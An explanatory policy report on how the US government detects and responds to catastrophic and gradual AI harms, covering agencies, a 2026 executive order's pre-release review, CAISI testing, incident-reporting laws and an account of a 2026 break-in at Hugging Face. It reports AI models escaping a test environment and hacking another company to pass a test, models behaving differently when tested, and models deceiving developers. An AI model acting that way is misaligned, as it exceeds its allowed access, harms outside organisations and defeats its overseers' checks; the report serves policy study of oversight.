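# How the US government can detect and respond to catastrophic and gradual harms from AI

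## What fast response to AI harm requires, and which agencies provide it

Several federal agencies and a few states respond to harm from artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States, and no single regulator is in charge. The work includes noticing that an AI system is doing damage or soon could, judging how bad the damage is, and stopping it, perhaps by ordering a company to withdraw a product or by telling hospitals to patch their computers. Much of the knowledge this requires is outside government. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a report by Egan, Michaels and Withers published in November 2025 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, says that private companies dominate the development of the most capable systems. It adds that, by default, the government can neither see what those companies are building nor assess its dangers.

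### Models, weights and jailbreaks

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called parameters or "weights", which the developer sets by training the model on data. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Which models qualify changes quickly. According to Egan and colleagues, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could complete software tasks that take a person about five minutes, while GPT-5, two and a half years later, could complete tasks that take a person two hours and 17 minutes.

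Most leading American developers keep their weights on their own servers and sell access, so they can watch how people use a model, tighten its safeguards or switch it off. The developer of an open-weight model (which many policy papers call "open-source") publishes the weights, so anyone can copy and run the model and nobody can recall it. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) points out that attackers can remove an open model's safeguards after its release, so they don't need a jailbreak. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, for instance by presenting a request for attack code as a classroom exercise.

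Harm can also start before a model is released. During internal deployment, when a developer uses a model inside the company, neither customers nor officials see what it does. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suspect that some of the most serious future risks will come from internal deployment. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached the internet without authorisation. According to CNAS, this was the first publicly known incident of its kind.

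### Two kinds of harm

Catastrophic harm is sudden harm on a very large scale, such as mass casualties or the failure of critical infrastructure. For example, an attacker could use a model to find an unknown flaw in the control software of several hundred water utilities and stop their pumps in one night. The failure would be obvious by morning and the government would have little time to respond, although investigators might need much longer to establish that a model was involved. The government faced a similar concern in April 2026, when the developer Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with powerful cybersecurity abilities. Major companies with early access warned that it could undermine the security of critical American infrastructure.

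Gradual harm, or insidious harm, accumulates through many small or hard-to-attribute effects, so no single event reveals it. Suppose benefit offices across the country adopt the same model to screen claims, and it wrongly rejects one valid claim in 200. An office with 400 valid claims a month would turn away two eligible people, which looks like ordinary clerical error. Across 5,000 such offices, that would be 10,000 people a month, or 120,000 a year. Officials would have plenty of time to act, but no particular day would prompt them to, because day 300 looks much like day 30.

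Waiting for better evidence in such a case lets the harm grow. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a briefing booklet for policymakers, describes a tradeoff between acting early on incomplete information and waiting while the risks change, with no agreed baseline for how well a system should perform in high-risk settings. It suggests asking anyone proposing a policy whether they expect decisive evidence to arrive before it is too late to act. It also proposes that government track a few early-warning indicators and tie them to decision points. The proposal is aimed at jumps in AI capability, but it also applies to gradual harm, which has no obvious moment that prompts a response. The benefits agency could have created one by deciding beforehand that a certain rate of successful appeals would trigger an audit.

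### The response cycle and its clock

A full response has eight steps: warning, report, severity judgement, decision, order, containment, recovery and review. For the water utilities, the warning might come from a pre-release test in which the model finds flaws of this type. The report might come from a utility whose pumps have stopped, or from the developer, if it notices a user with an unusual interest in pump controllers. Someone then has to judge severity, since one town's broken equipment and a national attack can look alike for the first few hours. An official with authority decides what to do, and the government needs a legal power that covers the case to order others to do it. To contain the attack, the developer closes the attacker's accounts and the utilities take the software offline. Recovery restores the water supply, and a review establishes what went wrong so that the next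 warning comes sooner.

Lead time is the interval between the first usable warning and the harm. The government can prevent the harm only if all the steps from warning to containment together take less than the lead time. Otherwise it can only limit the damage. Halving the time an agency takes to decide helps little if lawyers then spend three months looking for the legal authority to issue the order.

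The US government's response times range from days to years, as examples from Egan and colleagues show. In 2024 the federal cybersecurity agency told civilian departments to disconnect a flawed remote-access product within two days. The CARES Act, the pandemic relief law of March 2020, took slightly over a week from the start of negotiations to the president's signature. An ordinary federal regulation takes two to three years from proposal to final implementation. By comparison, the length of the software tasks that AI models could complete nearly tripled in the 180 days between a presidential order of January 2025 and the AI plan it commissioned. The two fast responses are weak evidence of how quickly the government would act on a danger that has only been forecast, because in one the legal power already existed and in the other a crisis was already killing people.

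How much lead time defenders need depends on what they have to do. Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that Mythos was an easy case. Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and other firms that control important software used a private version of the model to find and patch their own vulnerabilities, and they might have needed only a few weeks. A few weeks of warning would help very little against a model that helped someone design a pathogen, because vaccines, protective stockpiles and systems for spotting outbreaks take far longer to build than a software patch.

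Testing the newest models is one way to get more warning. Egan and colleagues note that once a frontier model shows some ability, cheaper, foreign or open-weight models reliably show it a short time later. Testing frontier models therefore also helps forecast which abilities many more people will soon have access to.

How much speed matters also depends on reversibility, the extent to which a later decision can undo an earlier one. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but it can't recall model weights once it has published them. Leicht and Phillips-Robins also treat exports of advanced AI chips as irreversible, since the government may have no remedy once the chips have left the country. The only useful response to an irreversible step comes before it is taken, because even a very fast reaction afterwards is too late.

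The effects of overreaction can also be hard to reverse, which weakens the case for restricting first and asking questions later, even though officials can always lift a restriction. Egan and colleagues point to nuclear power. The Three Mile Island accident killed nobody, yet after it and Chernobyl the United States approved no new reactors for more than 30 years. Construction costs also contributed, so the comparison is loose, but it shows a real way for a government to do lasting damage by acting hastily. They also cite the public letter of early 2023 in which more than 1,000 technology leaders called for a pause in training models larger than GPT-4. They argue that if governments had complied, the country would have forgone transformative breakthroughs because of speculative fears.

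### Three capacities

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* identifies three capacities the government needs. Situational awareness is the ability to detect, analyse and understand new AI capabilities and risks. It requires information from developers, and people inside government who can interpret it. Agile policymaking is the ability to change rules and use legal powers quickly when a risk turns out to be real. Incident response is the ability to contain, manage and learn from a serious incident.

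These three capacities match the cycle fairly well. Awareness covers warnings and the interpretation of reports, agility covers decisions and orders, and incident response covers everything from containment onwards. Judging severity falls between awareness and agility, so there is a risk that no one will be responsible for it. Egan and colleagues think that each capacity helps the others. For example, testers learn from a review of one incident what to look for next, and the review may also show that a rule needs changing. They found that the administration's July 2025 AI plan fell short on policy agility because, although it improved the flow of information, it included no mechanism for changing policy rapidly when a model crosses a dangerous threshold.

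They favor preparation partly because officials who have rehearsed a response, and who have several measures to choose from, are less likely to panic and impose a ban. Leicht and Phillips-Robins similarly argue that if civilian agencies cannot handle an AI threat, the job will pass to the military and the intelligence agencies, which lean towards secrecy and central control. But responding quickly usually means fewer hearings, shorter comment periods and more discretion for the president. Egan and colleagues accept that agility must not weaken democratic accountability, and they note that critics already say one existing shortcut, which lets agencies issue a rule first and take comments afterwards, is overused.

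CNAS wrote the framework for national security risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems, which limits its use for gradual harms. The government could have all three capacities and still miss the misjudged benefit claims, unless someone had decided to count them.

### Who does what

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the closest thing the government has to a central pool of expertise on frontier models. It tests models, often before release, under voluntary agreements with companies. Documents from October 2026 call it CAISSI because an order of 29 September required the government to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" (Free Press Journal, *Donald Trump Announces Creation of ‘Super Intelligence Task Force’*).

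The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, writes the playbooks that civilian agencies follow in a cyber incident and runs exercises with industry. It can order those agencies to fix or disconnect a system within days. Most private companies are free to ignore its advice.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the military's signals intelligence and code-making agency, can require similar measures on national security systems. Since June 2026, it has also determined which models have serious enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models".

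The Bureau of Industry and Security, also in the Commerce Department, controls exports of sensitive technology, including advanced chips. It can send a company an "is-informed letter", a private notice that the company now needs a licence for a given export. This lets the bureau act against one company without first writing a rule for all companies.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, may be the most relevant federal body for gradual harm. A 2025 White House order told the FTC's chairman to issue a policy statement on how that ban applies to AI models, but this instruction was in a section about overriding state laws.

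The White House assigns tasks to agencies by executive order and settles disputes among them. A president who declares a national emergency can also use more than 130 statutory powers, most of which are unavailable otherwise.

States fill some of the gaps. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in late September 2025, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents to the state's emergency services, and protect whistleblowers. New York has also legislated on frontier models. In June 2026, the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft bill in Congress that would temporarily suspend certain state AI laws. Egan and colleagues see merit in a single national standard because state officials lack national security expertise and a patchwork of rules burdens small firms. But they warn that striking down the state laws without a federal replacement would leave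 critical gaps.

### From the 2023 reporting order to the 2026 task force

For just under 15 months, *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required AI developers to report to the federal government. President Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents influence over industry for national defence. It required regular reports on the development of powerful models with both civilian and military uses. Companies also had to share the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, according to the National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain*. Critics objected that Biden had stretched a defence law to cover peacetime regulation without an urgent need.

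The AI Action Plan of July 2025, which came next, relied on cooperation. It promoted rapid AI development but included a passage on what to do "if systems fail". It recommended that CAISI work with industry to include AI in the standards and equipment of incident response teams, including the "fly-away kits" that responders carry to a site, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. It also called for agencies to update CISA's playbooks for AI, and for Homeland Security to set up a centre where infrastructure operators could share news of AI-related threats. Progress on the standards seems to have been slow. On 14 May 2026, almost ten months after the plan, Raunak and Cihon (2026), in a NIST slide presentation titled *AI Incident Management*, were still "sketching the problem space".

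By then Mythos had made the administration more cautious about AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* contrasts this caution with the hands-off policy of 2025. Some officials suggested licensing. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, wanted developers to prove a model safe before release, as drug makers must. The investor Marc Andreessen and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, among others, had long dismissed most such dangers as hypothetical, though Leicht and Phillips-Robins quote Sacks conceding that the cyber risks from Mythos were "more on the real side".

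The White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which Trump signed on 2 June, made review voluntary and stated that it created no licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part. Less than two weeks after the signing, the administration cut off access to Mythos and blocked the public release of OpenAI's latest model. It lifted both restrictions at the end of June. On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI but did not say what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

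## Getting warning before a dangerous model is released

The review that President Trump ordered in June 2026 is the government's main formal way of learning about a dangerous model before outsiders can use it. CAISI also has older testing agreements with the leading developers. Both depend on companies choosing to take part. Since the summer, the government has not made most of its rules and findings public.

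### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The legal basis for the review is Section 3 of the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to create a classified test of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary arrangement for getting early access to models. They had to consult several other offices, including NIST.

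The test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score. The tasks are secret, but in a typical cyber benchmark a model has to find a flaw in a program, write code that exploits it, or move from one compromised computer to the rest of a network. The agencies set a threshold, and a model that reaches it can become a covered frontier model. The NSA's director decides whether it does, after consulting the National Cyber Director (who coordinates cyber policy from the White House), the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and other defence officials. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, isn't on that list, so it has no formal part in judging a particular model. Juan Londoño of the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute thought the order was a step in the right direction but, PBS reported, said that giving the NSA's director so much discretion set a "dangerous precedent".

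A developer can start the process by asking the government whether a model it is still building would count as covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The period ends when those first outside companies get the model, not at public release, as press accounts often say. If a developer planned to give a model to a few banks and software makers on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September, two months before the public. But 30 days is only a maximum, so a developer that gave the government the model two days before those partners got it would also be following the order. According to Gizmodo, an earlier draft of the order called for 90 days.

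The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The order's aims here are secure innovation and better protection for critical infrastructure, so the obvious partners are firms like Mozilla, which used early access to Mythos to patch its software. The choice of partners has become contentious, partly because early access is worth money.

Section 3 ends with a clause that bars reading the section as authorising a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model. But the clause limits only section 3, and a later part of the order leaves agencies' other legal powers untouched. On a literal reading, the Commerce Department therefore did not violate the clause when it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models ten days after the order was signed.

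An analysis in Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created compulsory permits through the order, because it invokes no statute that would allow them. Adam Conner, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, thinks the practice has already departed from the order's text. He argues that a developer that has watched the government take a competitor's product off the market will not feel free to refuse a request. Both may be right, since the first claim is about the law and the second is about pressure on companies. It is hard to predict how that pressure will affect early warning. More companies may hand over their models, but they may volunteer less about a worrying result if they fear it will prevent a launch.

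### What CAISI's tests can and cannot show

CAISI's own testing agreements predate the order. The centre, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). MeriTalk reported that it had by then renegotiated the two earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

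The agreements let CAISI test a model both before and after its release. Developers may also supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testers can use a version without safeguards to learn how much help an attacker would get if a jailbreak worked or if someone stole the weights, and the ordinary version to learn how hard the safeguards are to bypass. Testing after release is useful because a model's abilities can grow without retraining, for instance when someone connects it to better software tools.

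Success in such a test is strong evidence that a model has a dangerous ability, while failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks one. If a model breaks into a realistic copy of a hospital network, it has the ability to do so. But if a model attempts an intrusion 100 times and fails every time, the testers can be 95% confident only that its true success rate is below about 3%. At 3%, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts could expect about 30 successes.

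The model may also have failed because the testers wrote poor instructions or gave it too little time, or because it recognised the test and behaved differently. And testers look only for dangers that someone has thought of. But a good score may overstate what the model could do to a real bank, because a practice network usually has no alert defenders. A single test is therefore better at revealing danger than at showing that a model is safe.

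How many people a warning reaches depends on who learns the test results. The early agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing, as the Congressional Research Service points out, and they did not include every frontier company. Since then the public has been able to see even less. In May the Commerce Department removed the part of its website about the three new agreements without explanation, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing. CAISI was expected to keep testing and to share its findings inside government.

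That arrangement can still warn the NSA or the Treasury, but a regional hospital outside the group of trusted partners learns nothing from an unpublished test. Members of both parties objected to the halt. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser about the reports. Senator Budd's office (2026) argued in a statement that CAISI's published research helps American developers of both models and benchmarks. In August Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a Democrat, complained that the halt also covered CAISI's work on Chinese models, which it was supposed to evaluate under the administration's own AI plan. The case for secrecy is weaker for those models. Anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it, so a published assessment reveals little that a determined attacker could not find out.

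### The framework that nobody outside may read

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, a White House official told Axios. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through the framework with invited companies. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller firms among those present. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source companies were generally left out, so the smaller firms in the room may have been exceptions.

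Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people who attended briefings and talked to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term. During the government's 30 days, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, employees would have only limited access to it, and detailed logs would record who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would review the model.

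Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This lets the government test something very like the product customers will get. But by then the developer has a launch date, and fixing a serious problem is more expensive than it would have been two months earlier.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that says it works to prevent authoritarian government in the US, tried to get the text through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. It sent requests to four agencies on 7 August, received nothing, and sued on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argues that the order classified only the benchmarking method, so the 30-day access period and the choice of partners could be disclosed. It also argues that delay would make the records useless, because models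 were already going through the review and California legislators were about to vote on AI standards without seeing the federal ones.

The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. In a letter of 30 October, it withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the accompanying index, which lists the framework as a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 records, dated from 25 June to 17 September, are messages telling AI labs which trusted partners could have a covered model before release. The government was therefore clearing partners more than a month before the framework existed, and was still doing so in mid-September.

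The government says it drew the partners from customer lists that companies gave it in confidence, which suggests that selection begins with a developer's existing customers. On the framework's legal authority, the index refers to a draft executive order from May. It does not list a finished legal opinion, if one exists.

The letter claims that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and relies partly on an exemption for classified information. But in August, a White House official seemed to imply that the framework was unclassified, defending the decision to keep it private by telling Axios that unclassified material need not be "broadcast" to everyone. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November.

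There is a decent case for some secrecy. A developer that knew the benchmark's tasks could train a model to do badly on them, and a foreign government could learn which attacks American officials consider feasible. Thieves could use a public list of trusted partners to work out where to look for an unreleased model. Cairncross told a security conference in August that there were "specific security concerns" and that industry had been sensitive to them too, according to CyberScoop. A Semafor columnist explains the secrecy differently, saying the government has little to hide because methods for evaluating models are still so immature. If so, outside criticism would probably improve the methods.

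More than two dozen organisations from the left and right, including Americans for Prosperity and Public Citizen, asked the White House in September to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy would erode public trust and entrench the largest labs, since smaller developers can't prepare for rules they haven't read. Allied governments have the same difficulty, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with them.

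Critics worry even more about abuse. Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, imagines an administration secretly naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out its Democratic counterpart. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, adds that the Trump administration has already retaliated against AI companies. Conner's example is extreme, and neither author offers evidence that anything like it has happened, but under the present arrangement outsiders would not be able to tell if it had.

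The arguments for secrecy mostly concern the test questions and the partner list. They don't justify keeping the procedure secret, including who may submit a model, which office answers, and how long an answer takes. Publishing those seven pages with the sensitive details removed would do little harm, and it would help a small company that finds something alarming in its own model and doesn't know whom to tell.

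### Telling defenders first

In 2024, O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities for cases like that one. A dual-use capability, such as finding flaws in software, has both beneficial and harmful applications. Coordinated disclosure comes from computer security, where a researcher who discovers a flaw in a program tells the maker privately, allows time for a patch (commonly 90 days), and only then publishes.

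In the AI version, a finder reports a worrying capability to a coordinator, who alerts the defenders before the public hears of it. The finder can be the developer, an outside tester or an academic. Suppose a university team discovers that a released model, combined with a free software tool, can find exploitable flaws in the pump controllers that water utilities use. The team tells the coordinator, a federal office. The coordinator asks CAISI to reproduce the result, then tells the controller manufacturer, the model's developer and CISA. The manufacturer writes a patch, the utilities install it, and the team publishes its paper two months later.

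Such a system would collect reports of dangers that the section 3 review misses, because anyone could report any kind of danger at any time. The order's clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities does something similar, but a dangerous ability in a model is harder to deal with. Software usually has an owner who can repair a flaw. If a model gives good advice on growing a dangerous virus, its developer can tighten the model's safeguards, but there may be no equivalent of a patch that other people can install to protect themselves.

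The report itself is also dangerous, since it may explain how to cause the harm it warns about. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems would attract hackers, and a coordinator's files would be an obvious target. Companies would also need some assurance that reporting a capability would not automatically lead to a ban, because otherwise their safest course would be to avoid looking for such capabilities thoroughly.

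### Internal use, open weights and biology

Under section 3, a developer offers access to a model in the weeks before its planned release, so a model kept for internal use may never be reviewed. Staff can use a powerful model for months before any launch. The reported limits on employee access would help only during the review, and the preference for nearly finished models delays that review.

California has gone a little further. Its Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to regularly send the state's emergency services summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. But the state officials who receive these summaries cannot test the models themselves.

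The framework leaves out open-weight models, according to Axios' sources, and explicitly does not restrict them after release. One argument for this is that a review could slow American open-weight developers but would not bind Chinese ones, who have no reason to volunteer. But nobody can recall published weights, so warning before release is most valuable for these models.

Tests of closed models give officials some indirect warning about open models, which tend to catch up. But if the NSA finds that a closed model can take over industrial control systems, the finding won't protect utilities unless somebody tells them about it, which is another argument for a coordinator.

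The order's benchmark measures only cyber abilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at helping someone assemble a pathogen could fall below the threshold. The framework reportedly uses the phrase "national security risks", which might be broad enough to include biological risks, but outsiders can't check how officials interpret it.

CAISI is a partial backstop, because when the Commerce Department gave the centre its present name in June 2025, it listed biosecurity and chemical weapons beside cybersecurity as risks to examine. But thirty days is far too short to prepare vaccines or stockpiles, so even a perfect biological test would be useful only if the warning came while the model was still in training, or from an earlier model whose scores were rising quickly.

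### Evaluators, whistleblowers and spies

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays.

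People in this position can see a model while only staff are using it, which makes them the most promising answer so far to the problem of internal deployment. The comparison to bank examiners makes the arrangement look somewhat stronger than it is. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can punish the bank, and the bank can't ask the examiner to leave. METR has no such authority behind it and is there because Anthropic invited it. An evaluator who found something urgent would also need a government office to call that same day, since a redacted report weeks later would do little to stop an imminent attack.

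Whistleblowers can tell officials things a company would prefer to keep from them. A safety researcher may know that managers ignored a bad test result, or that the company gave the government a weaker version of a model than the one its own staff use. Benchmarks wouldn't reveal either problem. Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. It also protects employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, but that leaves out many engineers who might notice something first. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would cover AI workers more broadly. Tips come at unpredictable times, some are mistaken, and some come from people with a grudge. They are most useful as a reason to run a test or ask a company a pointed question.

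Intelligence agencies may be the only source of early warning about models from foreign developers, who take no part in any of these schemes. The agencies can learn that a laboratory abroad has an unreleased model with strong hacking skills, or that a criminal group has begun to automate its attacks. But this information is often fragmentary and highly classified, and few employees at a water utility have the clearance to read it. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it exploits unpatched software flaws to spy. The government has an interagency process for deciding whether to disclose such flaws, and whoever decides what to do about a model that finds hundreds of them will face the same conflict more often.

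Most of these sources will produce weak signals, scattered across different offices. A standing council with members from CAISI, the NSA, CISA and the health agencies could meet weekly to combine them. Suppose officials think there is a 1% chance that a certain model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon. Three reports then arrive: an odd test score, a tip from an employee and an intercepted message. Each is three times as likely to appear if the danger is real as if it isn't. An office that sees only one report should raise its estimate to about 3%, and would probably do nothing. A council that sees all three should raise it to about 21%, which is more than enough to justify calling the developer that afternoon.

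This works only if the reports are independent. If the employee had read about the odd test score, two of the three signals would be the same signal, and the right figure would be about 8%. A council that met every week would also feel some pressure to find something to worry about. Its members could guard against this by recording their probabilities at each meeting and checking a year later whether they had been too nervous or too calm.

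## Getting reports when an AI system has caused harm or nearly did

Tests before release will miss some dangers, and some accidents happen during testing. Officials then depend on others to report what went wrong. Since January 2026, California has required frontier developers to report serious incidents. But that requirement did not cover the year's best-known AI incident, in which OpenAI models being tested broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

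### What a reporting duty has to settle

Anyone who writes a reporting duty has to decide who must report, which events count, which office receives the report, how soon it is due, and how far to protect those who report from lawsuits and publicity. In the water utility example, if only the utilities had to report, officials would learn that pumps had stopped but nothing about the model involved. If only the developer had to report, officials would get a report only if the developer connected a suspicious customer with dry taps in another state. A one-day deadline produces rough reports with mistakes, but the more careful reports produced under a one-month deadline arrive too late to help the next utility.

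How a reporting system should be designed depends on what the reports are for. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, put the policy goal first among seven design dimensions. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, likewise wants policymakers to tie cyber reporting to its public purposes. An emergency response office needs a phone call within hours. Engineers who want to learn from a failure can wait weeks, but they need details that a company's lawyers would rather withhold.

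The table compares five sets of rules. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are state laws on frontier models. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, covers cyberattacks whether or not AI played a part. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) in June 2026. Three federal agencies published voluntary guidance in October. Illinois also has a frontier-model law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's and New York's.

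| Rule | Legal status | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers, to the state Office of Emergency Services | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of model weights, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises such a risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
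| RAISE Act (New York) | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Critical safety incidents, on California's model | 72 hours |
| CIRCIA (federal) | Law, but the final rule was still under White House review on 10 November 2026 | Covered companies in 16 infrastructure sectors, to CISA | Substantial cyber incidents; ransom payments | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours for ransom payments |
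| H.R. 9477 (federal) | Bill, referred to a House committee on 25 June 2026 | Developers of models that Commerce designates, to the Secretary of Commerce | Attempts to evade control, weight theft, dangerous capabilities, and some near misses | 7 days from knowledge or reasonable belief; sooner if serious harm is imminent or ongoing |
| October 2026 guidance (federal) | Voluntary | Organisations that train or test highly capable agents | AI control incidents and near misses | None that binds |

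California's reporting trigger is narrow. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Apart from the clause on deception, a developer does not have to report anything until somebody has been hurt or a disaster has occurred. H.R. 9477 is much broader, because it would require a developer to report a dangerous capability even if nobody had used it. CIRCIA requires the victim to report, but the victim may not know that an AI model was involved.

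None of these rules would reveal the wrongly rejected benefit claims, because each applies only after an event. Officials are more likely to find that kind of harm in complaints and other data collected over time.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) also gives the most generous protection to those who report incidents. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and no government could use the information to regulate that developer or bring an enforcement action. Reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Agencies could still act on a report to prevent harm, and a court could hold the developer liable on evidence obtained elsewhere.

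This is a big concession. A regulator might learn from a report that a company had ignored its own safety rules and then have to prove it from scratch. But without a promise like this, a company's lawyers have good reason to describe an incident as vaguely as they can. The bill also sets a fine of up to $2 million for each day of a violation, so a company that filed ten days late could owe $20 million. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. California also exempts incident reports from public-records requests, though the state may share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, according to another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

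### The federal guidance of October 2026

The most detailed federal advice on AI incidents is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It came out on 16 October, after a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations or websites (Johnson, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, 2026).

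The agencies divide the work into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. A company prepares by giving each agent (a model that can act on its own, for instance by running programs) access only to what its task needs. It also builds ways to cut the agent off quickly, rehearses its response, and sets up a channel for outsiders to report trouble. To detect problems, it watches for unexpected activity and protects its monitoring tools. To respond, it preserves the evidence and shuts the activity down. Recovery means checking and strengthening containment before the agents start work again. Reporting means coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

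In an AI control incident (the agencies call it an "SI control incident"), an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break limits its operator set. The limits can be implicit, and the incident need not harm any outsider. If a criminal uses hidden instructions to trick an agent into stealing a file, the agencies treat the theft as instructed, so it isn't primarily a control incident. An agent can also cause a control incident without hacking, for example by making an unauthorised payment or contacting a stranger without permission.

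A near miss is an event that caused no control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The near-miss clause in H.R. 9477 is narrower, covering only cases in which something other than the developer's safeguards prevented the harm. It would apply if a model gave a curious student serious help with a chemical weapon and no harm followed because the student never meant to build one, but not if the developer's filter had blocked the answer.

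The bill's version keeps the number of reports down by excluding the bad requests that filters routinely block. It also picks out the cases where a safeguard was missing. But it leaves out cases in which three safeguards failed and a fourth worked, which other developers would want to know about.

Notifying the government is the ninth of ten voluntary practices, and the agencies gained no new power to ask questions. Parts of the system for handling such reports are also unfinished. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed sharing incident information and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work. The October guidance recommends that companies score the severity of incidents but leaves a common scale for later.

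### The Hugging Face break-in, day by day

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, the incident began on 8 July 2026, when models taking a test of hacking ability reached the public internet without permission, looking for material that would help them pass. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four of its private code repositories. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so the failure occurred during internal use.

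Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It ended the attack two days later, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarised by Tom's Hardware, which would put detection at about 11 July. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It did not yet know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

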